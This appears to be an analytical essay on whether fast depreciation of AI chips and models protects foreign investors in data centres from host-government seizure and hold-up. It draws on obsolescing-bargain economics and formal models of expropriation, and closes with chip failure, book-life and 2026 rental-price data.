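# Whether fast-depreciating AI chips and models protect investors from seizure and hold-up

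## Hold-up, sunk investment and what is claimed about AI assets

A company that builds a mine, refinery or factory abroad cannot take it home if the host government raises its taxes, demands a share in the business or takes it over. Ordinary traders do not run this risk because they can sell elsewhere if a customer changes the terms. Economists have written about the risk since the 1950s, mostly for oil and metals. It now also applies to AI companies, which are investing large sums in data centres outside their home countries. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) puts the foreign data-centre investment that companies announced in 2025 at over $320 billion, nearly a quarter of all foreign direct investment spending worldwide.

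An AI data centre, a building full of specialised chips that train and run AI models, may differ from a mine in how fast its contents age. Whoever seized one might soon want newer chips and models, and would have to ask for them from the people they had taken it from. Whether that need protects investors is an open question. It arises for any host, meaning the state, or the member of a joint project, that has the assets on its territory or under its control. Contributors supply money, chips, designs or staff to a project they do not physically control.

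### Hold-up in numbers

Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner after it has made an investment it cannot take back. Suppose a firm spends 100 on a plant beside its only customer. The plant costs 5 a year to run and will be worthless after ten years. Once built, it would fetch 10 from any other buyer. The firm and the customer agree on a price of 20 a year for the whole output. Ignoring interest, the firm receives 200 over ten years, of which 50 covers running costs, 100 repays the plant and 50 is profit. Before building, the firm would have refused anything under 15 a year, because it breaks even at 15.

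Once the plant is built, the customer offers 7. The firm can refuse, close down and sell the plant for 10, or it can accept, clear 2 a year over its running costs and collect 20 over ten years. It accepts, and loses 80 of the 100 it spent. It would have accepted anything above 6. Building the plant has therefore lowered the firm's minimum price from 15 to 6. The difference, 9 a year for ten years, equals the 90 that the firm cannot recover by selling, which is its sunk investment. If the plant could be resold for 95, the customer could push the price no lower than 14.5, even though the firm had spent just as much.

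The customer can also lose from hold-up, because a firm that expects it builds a smaller plant or none. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, credit a 1984 paper by Grout with showing formally that shareholders provide too little equipment if workers can renegotiate the division of profits after the equipment is paid for. The plant's owner can also hold up the customer by raising the price, if the customer has arranged its own factory around the plant's output and has no second supplier.

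Two firms in one country can deal with hold-up by signing a long contract and going to court over it, or by merging. Neither works well against a government, which makes the law in its own territory. Thomas and Worrall call international contracts "practically impossible to enforce". The United Nations General Assembly affirmed in 1974 that every state has the right to nationalise foreign property, with its own tribunals settling disputes over compensation. An international arbitration centre issues legally binding judgements on investment disputes, but in Thomas and Worrall's view it cannot make a host government pay more than that government is willing to.

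### The obsolescing bargain

Hold-up by a government is usually called the obsolescing bargain. The American economist Raymond Vernon introduced the term in 1971 for the idea that an investor loses bargaining power once its investment is sunk in the host country.

At the start, the host country may have copper in the ground but lack the engineers, loans or access to buyers it needs to mine and sell it. The foreign company has all of these and can take them to another country. Charles Kindleberger, whose 1969 lectures contain an earlier form of the idea, described the range within which the two can settle. It runs from the point where the company earns just enough to make the investment worthwhile to the point where the host would as soon leave the copper in the ground. When several countries compete for the same company, the deal tends to fall near the end that is better for the company,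 and the host grants tax holidays, duty-free imports or subsidies.

Once the company has built the mine, the least it will accept falls, just as the firm's minimum price fell from 15 to 6. It will now stay on any terms that cover its running costs and leave it with more than the scrap value. The host's position has also improved in other ways. The mine has succeeded, so the terms that compensated the company for the risk of failure now look too generous, and some local people have learned to run it.

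After the investment is made, the host government usually demands less than the whole asset. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982. The countries of the Andean Pact, a South American trade bloc, required new foreign firms to sell 51 per cent of their ownership over 15 to 20 years. The most extreme step is outright seizure, which means taking control of existing assets against the investor's will. According to figures that Thomas and Worrall take from the political scientist Stephen Kobrin, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. By book value, that was 4.4 per cent of the foreign-owned stock in those countries. Most investors therefore kept their property, though the count leaves out hosts that only raised taxes.

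Some investors protected themselves by putting different stages of a business in different countries, so that no single host country had a complete operation. Others chose technology that was hard to run without outside help, kept introducing improvements, or held back part of the investment. Theodore Moran found that chemical and petrochemical companies built their plants in stages, so that they had something new to offer whenever the authorities pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government brought in a new energy programme. When it revived the project, it split the investment into six stages. One executive said the company wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there".

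People can now make a version of this argument about AI. The chemical companies gained leverage by building plants in instalments, which cost more than building them all at once. If AI equipment must be replaced every few years anyway, its owners invest in instalments without paying extra.

### What there is to seize in an AI project

*AI’s Political Impact* (2026), a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, applies Vernon's idea to AI by name. It notes that data centres and chip factories need large investments at fixed locations. Once the money is spent, the host can raise the tax rates it had promised, reopen the terms for land or power, require that data stay in the country and, in extreme cases, expropriate. The World Bank expects firms that fear this to commit for shorter periods and transfer fewer skills, similar to what the chemical companies did. The passage is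 too coarse in treating the data centre as a single sunk asset, because its parts differ in how easy they are to seize and how useful they are afterwards.

The site and its power supply are most like Vernon's mine, because the land, buildings, cooling and grid connections stay in place and the host often already controls the electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) cites Bank of America research that puts computing equipment at about 80 per cent of the capital cost of current data centres and everything else at about 20. If the plant in the example had been a data centre, only about 20 of the 100 would have gone into the site and its power supply.

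Most of the other 80 buys chips, which sell for similar prices around the world. An owner who is free to leave can unplug them and ship them out. By the strict definition, then, much of the money in a data centre is not sunk, or is sunk only to the extent that the chips have aged. Leaving still takes time, and in the Carnegie Endowment's model of data-centre returns, delay does more harm than expensive electricity or taxes. But if a host only wants a higher rent, the owner can leave. If the host blocks the chips' removal or refuses an export permit, they become as immovable as a mine. The chips therefore give a host little leverage for hold-up but are a good target for seizure.

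Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Seizing weights means copying them, so the owner keeps its own version and loses only exclusive control. Returning the file would not restore that control, because whoever took it could keep a copy. In *The Landlord Question*, an analysis of Saudi Arabia's plans, Jesse Marks finds no settled answer to whose law governs weights that an American laboratory trains in a Saudi data centre.

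The staff who keep the chips running and train the next model are the hardest part to take. A host can hire them or, at worst, stop them leaving, but it cannot make them work well, and those who are abroad when the seizure happens can stay away.

These parts often have different owners. Aykut and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which specialist developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty acquire the land, secure the power permits and build the cooling, and large cloud companies lease the space and install their own hardware. Seizing "the data centre" might therefore wrong a property company, a cloud company and an AI laboratory at once, and each could withhold something different in response. In the Saudi model, the host is the landlord, and tenants bring the chips, models and customers. Such a host has no need to seize the site, and it is also open to hold-up because its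 own money is sunk in buildings and power lines that are of little use without tenants.

Marks concludes the opposite, arguing that an AI landlord has more leverage than an oil exporter because data, weights, customer relationships and work that needs nearby servers are all on its property and hard to move. Weights seem to be his weakest example, since the tenant can keep a copy at home. Customers who need a nearby server are a better one.

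### The claim that ageing protects the investor

The contrary claim about AI holds that the bargain does not obsolesce, or does so much more slowly than in mining, because the assets do. In its strongest form it rests on four premises:

1. AI chips lose most of their value within a few years.
2. Newer models supersede a given model within months.
3. The seizer cannot replace either by itself.
4. The seizer knows this and cares about the future.

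If all four are true, a host that seizes a data centre would get a stock of chips and one generation of weights, and give up everything that would have followed. It would then have to go back to suppliers who have good reason to refuse, or to charge more because of the seizure. Each new generation of hardware would return the host to the start of Vernon's sequence, when it had a site and needed somebody else's technology. Contributors would not need a court because their agreement with the host would be self-enforcing, meaning that each side would keep it because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

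The claim that chips lose value quickly has had the most attention, usually from people worried about company accounts rather than seizure. Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, gives them a useful life of one to three years. But resale price is not quite the right measure of a chip's value to a seizer. A chip that no cloud company would buy still does the arithmetic it did when new, and a government that wants it for its army or police may not mind that a competitor's chip does the same work with less electricity. The same doubt applies to models. An old model is less useful to a seizer who has to compete with the newest ones, but some seizers don't have to.

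Whether a host can replace seized chips depends partly on who else will sell to it. Few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them; the Carnegie Endowment names Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. Few hosts could build such an industry, and certainly not before the seized chips had aged. But a host does not have to make chips if it can buy them from the contributors' rivals, or from one contributor that sells when the others refuse. A host may also learn from foreign investment. Marks contrasts Singapore, which spent thirty years turning foreign semiconductor investment into local skill, with Ireland, which has hosted the big cloud companies for decades and gained little technological expertise.

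The host's restraint depends on its expecting to want something later. Thomas and Worrall point out that if the two sides dealt with each other only once, or both knew which deal was the last, the host would certainly expropriate, and the company, knowing that, would never invest. Some hosts have not cared about future dealings. Fidel Castro, for example, announced in June 1960 that Cuba would "take and take until not even the nails of their shoes are left". Kobrin, more reassuringly, found mass seizures on ideological grounds in only a small minority of the countries that forced foreign firms out.

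A threat to withhold something also stops working once the contributor has carried it out. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka after it nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American companies. Having already lost the aid, the Sri Lankan government had nothing more to lose and went on to take over nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities.

AI's possible strategic importance adds a difficulty. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, which followed the May 2025 chip agreements between the United States and Gulf states, leaves open how leverage will shift over the years. Washington could limit export licences. The Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips, and one reason the article gives for seizure is that AI might become so important strategically that they felt they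 had to control it. A government that believed the next two years would settle its place in the world would be close to Thomas and Worrall's last deal, because it would have little reason to worry about chips in year five.

Few writers seem to have made the contrary claim in print, at least as an argument about seizure, though the worry it answers is common. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for example, lists price hikes and political interference among the dangers of relying on data centres in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment's study comes closest to the claim. It presents both sides of the dispute within two paragraphs, but doesn't weigh them against each other or use Vernon's term for either. It first says that AI systems need frequent updates, so a version running in a local data centre will fall behind without the provider. It then says that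 a government can more easily regulate and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one serving it from another continent.

It also describes a kind of leverage that the four premises do not address. A country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage share of the world's AI computing capacity could probably do real harm to everyone else by credibly threatening to take that capacity offline. A host that makes this threat does not need replacement chips or model updates, because it does not intend to run the data centre.

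## How depreciation changes the gain from seizing an asset

A host weighing seizure compares two streams of income. If it keeps to the agreement, it collects its share for as long as the project runs. If it seizes the assets, it collects everything they produce, but it loses the contributors' new equipment, upkeep and staff, and the income shrinks as the assets age. A small model with round, illustrative figures can show how much the speed of ageing matters.

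### The smallest share that deters seizure

Suppose an asset yields 1 a year after running costs, as long as its contributors keep replacing whatever wears out or becomes outdated. The agreement gives the host a share s of the yield, and the contributors pay for replacements out of the rest. The host discounts future payments at a rate r, so with r = 0.10 it values a payment due in a year at about 10 per cent less than the same payment today. If the payments continue forever, the host's share is worth s/r. With r = 0.10, the whole yield would be worth 10 and half of it would be worth 5.

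If the host seizes the asset, the contributors stop replacing anything. The host runs the asset at productivity f, where f = 1 would mean that it does as well as the contributors did. Output starts at f and falls at a rate d a year. Each later payment counts for less both because it comes later and because the asset has decayed, so the whole stream is worth f/(r + d). The host refrains from seizure if

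s/r ≥ f/(r + d)

and the smallest share that holds it back is therefore

s* = f · r/(r + d).

A host that can run the asset at 80 per cent of the contributors' productivity, and that discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, would need 80 per cent of the yield to leave the asset alone if it never aged, because the host could produce that much for ever on its own. If the asset loses 3 per cent of its output a year, as a durable industrial plant might, the host needs about 62 per cent. If the asset loses output at a rate of 35 per cent a year, which halves it about every two years, the host needs about 18 per cent.

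The relevant depreciation rate, d, is how fast the asset loses value in the seizer's use. For an army or police force running old chips, d may be much lower than the rate at which the chips' resale price falls.

Fast ageing also costs the contributors money. Suppose they need a return of 10 per cent a year on the money they have tied up, after paying for replacements. If courts could enforce the agreement and the host took nothing, a yield of 1 would pay for equipment worth up to 7.7 when d is 0.03, and up to 2.2 when d is 0.35. Once the host must receive its deterrent share, the limits fall to 3.0 and 1.8, so the danger of seizure rules out far more of the slow-ageing projects. But a contributor to the largest fast-ageing project receives 82 per cent of the yield and spends about 64 per cent of the yield on replacements, and it is protected only while it keeps paying for them.

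### Impatient hosts, rival suppliers and prizes

A host that discounts at 50 per cent a year instead of 10 needs about 47 per cent of the yield from the fast-ageing asset, up from 18 per cent. The share rises because an impatient host cares mostly about the next year or two, when the seized equipment still works. A politician would discount at 50 per cent if they discounted money at 10 per cent, expected to last two and a half years in office and did not care what happened afterwards.

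*Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) models how elections affect a president's decision to seize assets. Elections make seizure more attractive by shortening the president's horizon, but they also let voters punish a president who has scared off investors. In the model, more competition for office raises the risk of seizure up to a critical level and lowers it beyond that. Christensen's test on seven mineral sectors in 27 developing countries, from 1960 to 2002, largely supports these predictions, but it covers only assets that age slowly and are easy to sell.

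A replacement supplier changes the calculation more than impatience does. Suppose that, as the seized equipment decays, a rival of the contributors fills the capacity it leaves, and that each unit of new capacity leaves the host m a year after the rival has taken its payment. The smallest sufficient share becomes

s* = (f · r + m · d)/(r + d).

This is a weighted average of what the host can earn from the old equipment and what the rival would leave it. The faster the equipment depreciates, the more weight the rival's offer gets. With r = 0.10 and d = 0.35, that offer gets 78 per cent of the weight, and a rival that leaves the host half the yield raises the threshold from 18 to 57 per cent. For the slow-ageing plant, the same rival raises it only from 62 to 73 per cent. If the rival offers the host the same share it had before (m = s), the condition reduces to s ≥ f, which does not depend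 on d. Depreciation therefore deters seizure only to the extent that seizure worsens the terms on which the host can get the next generation of equipment.

The host may also gain something at the moment of seizure that does not decay, or that it values for reasons other than income. It might win popularity at home, gain a military capability in a crisis, or acquire model weights that a rival power wants. If this prize is worth B years of full output, it adds r · B to the smallest sufficient share. A prize worth two years of output adds 20 percentage points for the patient host and 100 for the impatient one, which no agreement could match. A penalty, such as frozen reserves or lost aid, counts as a negative prize and lowers the smallest sufficient share in the same way.

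The table gives the smallest share of the yield, in per cent, that deters a host with f = 0.8.

| Output lost per year (d) | Patient host (r = 0.10) | Impatient host (r = 0.50) | Patient host, rival leaves it half the yield | Patient host, prize worth two years' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 62 | 75 | 73 | 82 |
| 0.35 | 18 | 47 | 57 | 38 |

A government that expects AI to determine its place in the world within two years would have both a high r and a large B. The fast-depreciating asset would then be hardly safer from seizure than the mine.

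### When the investor can change the pace

The illustration fixes the host's share permanently and lets contributors only continue or stop. Thomas and Worrall allow both investment and payments to change over time. In the basic version of their 1990 paper, a foreign company decides each year how much to invest, the year turns out good or bad by chance, and the host then takes either the agreed payment or the whole output. The equipment lasts one year, so a host that breaks the agreement gains only one year's output. The company can respond only by permanently ending its investment.

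A company could keep the host from breaking the agreement with a small, constant investment and a constant payment, but Thomas and Worrall show that it does better by paying late. This works when the host values a promise of later payment as highly as cash today. As the payment date approaches, the host has more to lose by breaking the agreement, so the company can safely invest more. The company's best plan therefore starts with investment below the efficient level and no payment to the host. Investment then rises in steps and never falls. It reaches the efficient level if the host is patient enough, and otherwise levels off below it.

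In their worked example, half of all years produce nothing and the other half produce four times the square root of the investment, so the efficient investment is 1. Investment can reach that level if both sides value next year's income at two-thirds or more of this year's. At seven-eighths, their formulas give the following path, which moves one step after each good year and doesn't change after a bad year.

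| Stage | Investment | Value of the agreement to the host | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.26 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| After one good year | 0.43 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| After two good years | 0.70 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| After three good years | 1.00 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

While investment nearly quadruples, the company's expected future profit falls by about a fifth. In the abstract of the 1994 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Thomas and Worrall present this decline as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. The result bears directly on the claim about AI because the host's share grows at the company's expense even when equipment wears out completely each year, the limiting case of fast depreciation. Fast depreciation does limit the stake to one year's output. The company plans for the host's growing share from the start so that it can invest more.

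The steps come after good years because high output makes confiscation more tempting, so the company has to promise the host more for the future. A sudden rise in what an asset earns would have the same effect, even if the asset is depreciating as expected.

Thomas and Worrall then consider equipment that lasts more than a year. A fixed fraction of the stock wears out each year, and new investment adds to the rest. A host that seizes the assets gets the year's output and the remaining equipment. If it cannot operate the equipment without the company, they assume the host can sell it for its scrap value in a perfect market. A stock of 100 would fetch 97 if equipment loses 3 per cent a year and 65 if it loses 35 per cent. The more slowly equipment depreciates, the more the agreement must be worth to the host to deter seizure.

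Durable equipment is also cheaper to hold. With interest at 10 per cent, a stock of 100 costs about 13 a year at the slower rate of wear and about 45 at the faster one, so a company will want more of the durable kind and have more at risk. Once the stock has reached full size, the company spends 3 a year to maintain it in the slow case and 35 in the fast one, and it can threaten to withhold that spending. If the equipment lasted for ever, the spending would stop when the plant was complete, which is roughly the position of Vernon's copper company.

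The scrap value in this version understates the gain to a host whose own engineers can run the equipment for years, which is the case that f/(r + d) covers. It may overstate the gain to a host under sanctions, which may find no buyer for used chips at any price. The rate of decay matters a great deal to the capable host but hardly matters to the sanctioned one, which could do little with the equipment anyway.

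At the end of the paper, Thomas and Worrall discuss a weakness in the threat never to return: once the host has seized the output, the company would also do better to come back and start again. If both sides foresee this, the harshest believable punishment is a return to the opening terms, under which the host receives little and has to wait for it. In a simple case without good and bad years, full investment then requires both sides to value next year's income at no less than about 71 per cent of this year's, compared with 50 per cent if the company would stay away. In the illustration above, a contributor that is bound to return has the same effect as the rival supplier, and m is whatever it would leave the host the second time.

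### The investor's technical lead

The host government's choice also depends on how well it can run the asset by itself. *Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp, 2008), a draft of a later journal article, centres on this point. The government alone could earn only a fraction of the yearly profit that the company can earn from an immovable opportunity such as a gold mine. If the government seizes a year's output, the company leaves and the government must rely on its own technology from then on.

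No company invests, on any terms, if the government could earn more than a certain share of the company's profit on its own. Even a government that received the whole profit would be tempted to seize the output, because the output also includes the money the company spent that year. The maximum share depends on the government's patience. When doubling the investment raises output by about half, a government that values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's attracts investment as long as it could earn less than about 85 per cent of the company's profit on its own. The maximum falls to 59 per cent if the government values next year's income at 70 per cent of this year's, and to 35 per cent if it values it at 50 per cent.

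In the published article, *Expropriation risk and technology*, Opp (2012) describes the company's lead as a source of "endogenous property rights", or protection that comes from the relationship itself and needs no court. A government can therefore lose by becoming more competent. In one of the draft's examples, the government's long-run income rises with its ability until it could on its own earn 51 per cent of the company's profit. From there to 59 per cent, its income falls because the company has to invest less to keep seizure unattractive. Above 59 per cent, the company does not invest at all.

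The model also predicts that governments first seize the sectors where companies have only a small technical lead, and that these sectors are the last to attract private investors back when a patient government returns. When a government suddenly becomes impatient, perhaps after a change of regime, it seizes sectors where it could earn a smaller share of the company's profit than it would previously have required. A fall in the value it puts on next year's income from 90 to 50 per cent would expose every sector in which it could earn between 35 and 85 per cent of the company's profit. Opp finds the pattern in Kobrin's records, where extraction and utility companies faced a higher risk of seizure than manufacturers. He also points to Bolivia, where Evo Morales announced a takeover of the gas sector on winning office and had to abandon it in 2006 for lack of local expertise.

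In an AI data centre, the same order would put the building and power supply first, since many hosts can run those, then the installed chips, and finally the work of training new models. The order might change over time. A host's engineers learn to run the equipment they have, which raises f. If the next generation needs different skills, what they learned goes out of date along with the chips, and the contributors' lead widens again. Ageing equipment then protects the contributor both by raising d and by limiting the rise in f. The second effect depends on the new equipment being harder to run, a possibility Opp's model leaves out because it holds the technical gap constant.

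This protection may not extend to every owner in a project. Opp asks whether a company with a strong technical lead could deter the seizure of a company with a weak lead by threatening to leave. The threat is doubtful if the two are separate firms, because a government that had wanted to seize the stronger company could already have done so, and that company would be giving up a profitable business to avenge the other. A conglomerate that owned both could make the threat convincingly, which Opp offers as a reason why conglomerates are common in countries with weak courts. A property developer whose tenant is a cloud company therefore cannot count on the tenant's technology to protect the building.

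Opp adds that a one-off benefit from seizure, such as the satisfaction of control, affects the agreement in the same way as greater technical ability in the host. A large enough benefit can offset any technical lead the investor has over the host.

### Investing in instalments

A company can deliberately create a continuing flow of investment by dividing a project into parts. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, work out when this succeeds. They start from the worst case, in which a seller builds something for a buyer, no court can establish what the seller spent, and the buyer benefits whether or not it pays. If the seller builds everything at once, the buyer has no reason to pay afterwards, so a seller who foresees this builds nothing.

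The seller can build a small part, wait for the buyer to repay its cost, and then build the next. The buyer pays because refusing would save it one payment but lose it all the later parts. In their example, the ideal total investment is 1, and after every instalment there is a 10 per cent chance that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons. The first instalment can be 0.20, followed by about 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04, and the total approaches 0.81. On average the two sides obtain 90 per cent of the gain from a perfect contract, and this share approaches 100 per cent as the chance of an accidental break approaches zero.

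The instalments have to shrink because the seller's threat weakens as the work nears completion. When little is left to build, the buyer would rather keep the money than pay for a large final part. Pitchford and Snyder's seller loses bargaining power over time for the same reason as Vernon's copper company. Thomas and Worrall's company, by contrast, can invest more each time. The results differ because Pitchford and Snyder's seller is building toward a fixed total that does not wear out, while Thomas and Worrall's company starts again every year. If the equipment ages, the seller's position becomes more like that of Thomas and Worrall's company, because the seller never finishes building.

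Their solution has three conditions. First, neither side can know in advance which instalment will be the last. Otherwise the buyer would refuse to pay for it, the seller would refuse to build it, and the same reasoning would rule out each earlier instalment. A project with a published closing date fails this condition, whatever its equipment. Second, the buyer must be able to check and repay each part at no cost, since even a small fixed cost would eventually outweigh the gain from a late instalment. Third, the investment must divide into small parts. Chips meet this condition well because they arrive by the rack, but a grid connection, a cooling plant or a training run that is useless until it finishes does not.

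Che and Sákovics reach a similar conclusion in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (2004). Their model lets both parties keep investing until they agree on terms, whereas the standard account has each party invest once before they bargain. If the parties are patient enough, hold-up need not cause underinvestment. Their companion paper, *Contractual Remedies to the Holdup Problem* (2004), adds that continuing investment can make it best for assets that work only together to have different owners, while a single owner is usually best in models where everyone invests once. This gives some support to AI projects in which the host owns the site and the contributors own the chips. It does not help a separate property developer, whose tenant has little reason to leave on the developer's behalf.

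### Hold-up by the supplier

The host's dependence on the contributors protects them from seizure, but it also lets them push down the host's share. The threshold s* is the share at which the host is indifferent between keeping the agreement and taking over the ageing assets, so it is also the lowest share the contributors can impose before the host would rather take over. When d rises, s* falls, and the contributors can push the host's share down further.

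Suppose the host has spent 3, or three years' yield, on a site and power lines that have no other use. At a 10 per cent discount rate it needs 30 per cent of the yield to break even, and the contributors have promised it 35 per cent. Once the site is ready, they say they will supply the next chips only if the host accepts 18 per cent. With d = 0.35, seizing the present chips is worth no more to the host than that, so it accepts and recovers only 1.8 of the 3 it spent. If the equipment lost 70 per cent of its value a year, the contributors could push the share down to 10 per cent. If they could also disable the chips remotely, f would be close to zero, and so would the lowest share the host would accept. If the equipment aged slowly, the host would reject the 18 per cent offer, because seizing the equipment would be worth the equivalent of a 62 per cent share.

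Here the host, rather than the plant owner, is exposed to hold-up, and a host that foresees this has the same reason to build less. It can insist on a higher share before it spends the money, but afterwards the contributors' only reason to keep that promise is their wish to be trusted by other hosts.

There is some evidence of power shifting toward the foreign investor. Thomas and Worrall cite a study of the Mexican car industry by Bennett and Sharpe, who found that local businesses grew increasingly dependent on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them. Thomas and Worrall doubt that such effects usually outweigh the general tendency of the host's returns to rise, but their model has little room for these effects because the host in it invests no money of its own.

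*A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982) models a host country that can seize foreign capital but loses the foreigners' managerial skill if it does. When many foreign investors compete, a larger penalty for seizure raises the host's income, because its promise not to seize becomes more believable and more capital comes in. The host is worse off with a larger penalty if a single investor has a monopoly, because that investor keeps the benefit of the host's weaker position.

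Faster ageing works like a larger penalty because it leaves the host worse off after a seizure. It should therefore help a host that can choose among chip suppliers and model developers, and hurt one that depends on a single company or a single government's export licences. But the competition that protects the host can also make seizure harder to deter. In the example, a rival supplier willing to leave the host half the yield raises the floor from 18 to 57 per cent. The contributors can no longer push the host down to 18 per cent, and the 35 per cent they promised is no longer enough to deter seizure. They could avoid this only if the rival refused to supply a host that had seized somebody else's equipment.

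## How fast AI chips, data centres and models lose value

The depreciation rates used so far, 3 and 35 per cent a year, were only illustrations. Real rates are hard to establish, partly because people who disagree about how quickly AI chips age often mean different things by ageing. They may mean that a chip breaks, that it works as well as ever but falls behind newer chips that do the same job faster and on less electricity, or that its market price drops. The price depends on the first two, but also on supply and demand.

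Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes what a chip earns for the company using it, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same computing capability would cost to buy today. A government that seized chips to run them would care about what they earn, and one that meant to sell them would care about what buyers would pay. The cost of buying the same capability today limits what seized chips are worth to anyone who can still buy new ones, but not to a government that suppliers refuse to serve.

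### Wear and failure

Most of the evidence concerns Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The relevant ones, from oldest to newest, are the V100 (2018), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022), the H200 (2024), and the B200 and B300 from the Blackwell generation.

Kshirsagar bases part of his estimate of one to three years on an unnamed Google architect, who thought that chips running at 60 to 70 per cent of capacity would survive for one to two years, or three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. Public counts of failures are rare, but Meta gave one in 2024 when it described training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, Meta would have been losing about 9 per cent of its chips a year, and three-quarters would still have been running after three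 years. The count covers fairly new chips, though, so it is weak evidence of how many fail in the fifth or sixth year.

Google's own practice seems to conflict with its architect's estimate. Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, at full capacity, according to a note from the research firm Alpine Macro cited in Ma (2025), *What happens to old AI chips?*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said the same of A100s that the company sold six years ago, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Neither statement shows how many chips from those batches have failed, because both cover only chips still in use.

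Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster, which they call a DumpsterCluster, from 128 second-hand V100s and ran language models on it for a year. They first stress-tested the chips and removed the unsuitable ones, and they provide 10 per cent extra chips to cover failures. Old chips evidently stay usable for someone with the skill to sort them and a market for spares. A seizer under an embargo would have no warranty and would have to take spares from its own stock, so it seems reasonable to guess that it would lose about a tenth of its chips a year.

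### Falling behind newer chips

The second kind of ageing is much faster. Kshirsagar says Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, runs trained models four to five times as fast as an H100. His December 2025 follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, cites an index on which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient. The owner of a data centre with a fixed electricity supply can earn more by using it to run newer chips. If the gap grows wide enough, an old chip's output sells for less than its power and cooling cost, and the chip is worth nothing even though it still works. Kshirsagar thought rents had almost fallen to that point, covering only owners' running costs and a small margin.

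A100s probably still rented for more than they cost to run. An A100 was then renting for $1.35 an hour. A server with eight of them draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour each chip uses at most about 8 cents of electricity an hour. Cooling, staff and repairs cost extra, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the entire yearly operating cost of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at about $0.2 million, or 32 cents per chip per hour, and those chips use more than twice as much power as A100s.

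Kshirsagar's argument about limited electricity is stronger. At that winter's rental prices, an A100 earned about $1.70 for each kilowatt-hour it drew, and a rack of B200-class Blackwell chips earned about $2.70. An owner with limited power who could install either would choose the newer chips. But a government that had seized A100s and could not buy Blackwell chips would keep running the A100s, because they still earned many times what they cost to run.

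Cao and colleagues compared V100s, older chips that now cost almost nothing, with newer B200s. For each dollar of purchase price, the V100s produced about 35 times as much text per second from a small language model, and about three times as much from a larger one. They also used far more electricity for the same output, so their total cost was lower only where electricity was cheap. A host government that seizes chips pays nothing for them, and it often controls the price of electricity.

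### Book lives

A chip's book life, the number of years over which its owner spreads the cost, is the most public estimate of how long the chip lasts. Amazon's cloud business extended the book life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020, and its rivals followed. By 2023 the three largest cloud companies were using six years. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) describes the changes since then, and *Resetting GPU depreciation* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) compares the large companies with smaller firms that rent out only AI chips.

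| Company | Book life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some equipment | Cut from six to five for that equipment in early 2025 |
| Microsoft | Six years | Extended from four |
| Alphabet | Six years | Extended from four |
| Meta | Five and a half years for most servers | Extended in early 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | |
| Lambda | Five years | |
| Nebius | Four years | |

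Amazon said it made the cut because AI was developing faster. Meta moved the other way in the same reporting season. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, accused the large technology companies of stretching book lives to raise their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Kshirsagar calculates that if Microsoft spent $40 billion on computing hardware in a year, its yearly depreciation charge would be about $13 billion if it spread the cost over three years and half that over six.

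Cooper is not persuaded that the companies are cheating. A book life is how long a particular owner plans to use the equipment, so two honest companies can choose different book lives for the same chip. A company that plans to sell after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost, which narrows the difference in annual depreciation. An owner that overestimates the book life has to correct it later. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million, partly for equipment it had decided to retire early.

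The dispute has little bearing on seizure, because a government that does not have to compete with Amazon could keep using a server for years after Amazon would have retired it.

### Rents in 2026

At the end of 2025 the H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from more than $8 at one time, which seemed to support the pessimists. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian summary of figures from the price tracker Ornn Data, reports that rents for the H100 and B200 fell further in the first quarter, to about 23 per cent below their January level. Rents began to recover in April and May, and by October they were well above where they had started the year. Asianet Newsable gives the increases that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated from Ornn's data, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices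 for late November.

| Chip | Change in rent, January to October 2026 | Rent per hour, 28 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Small rise | |
| H100 | +35% | $2.95 |
| H200 | +160% | $6.88 |
| B200 | +120% | $9.52 |

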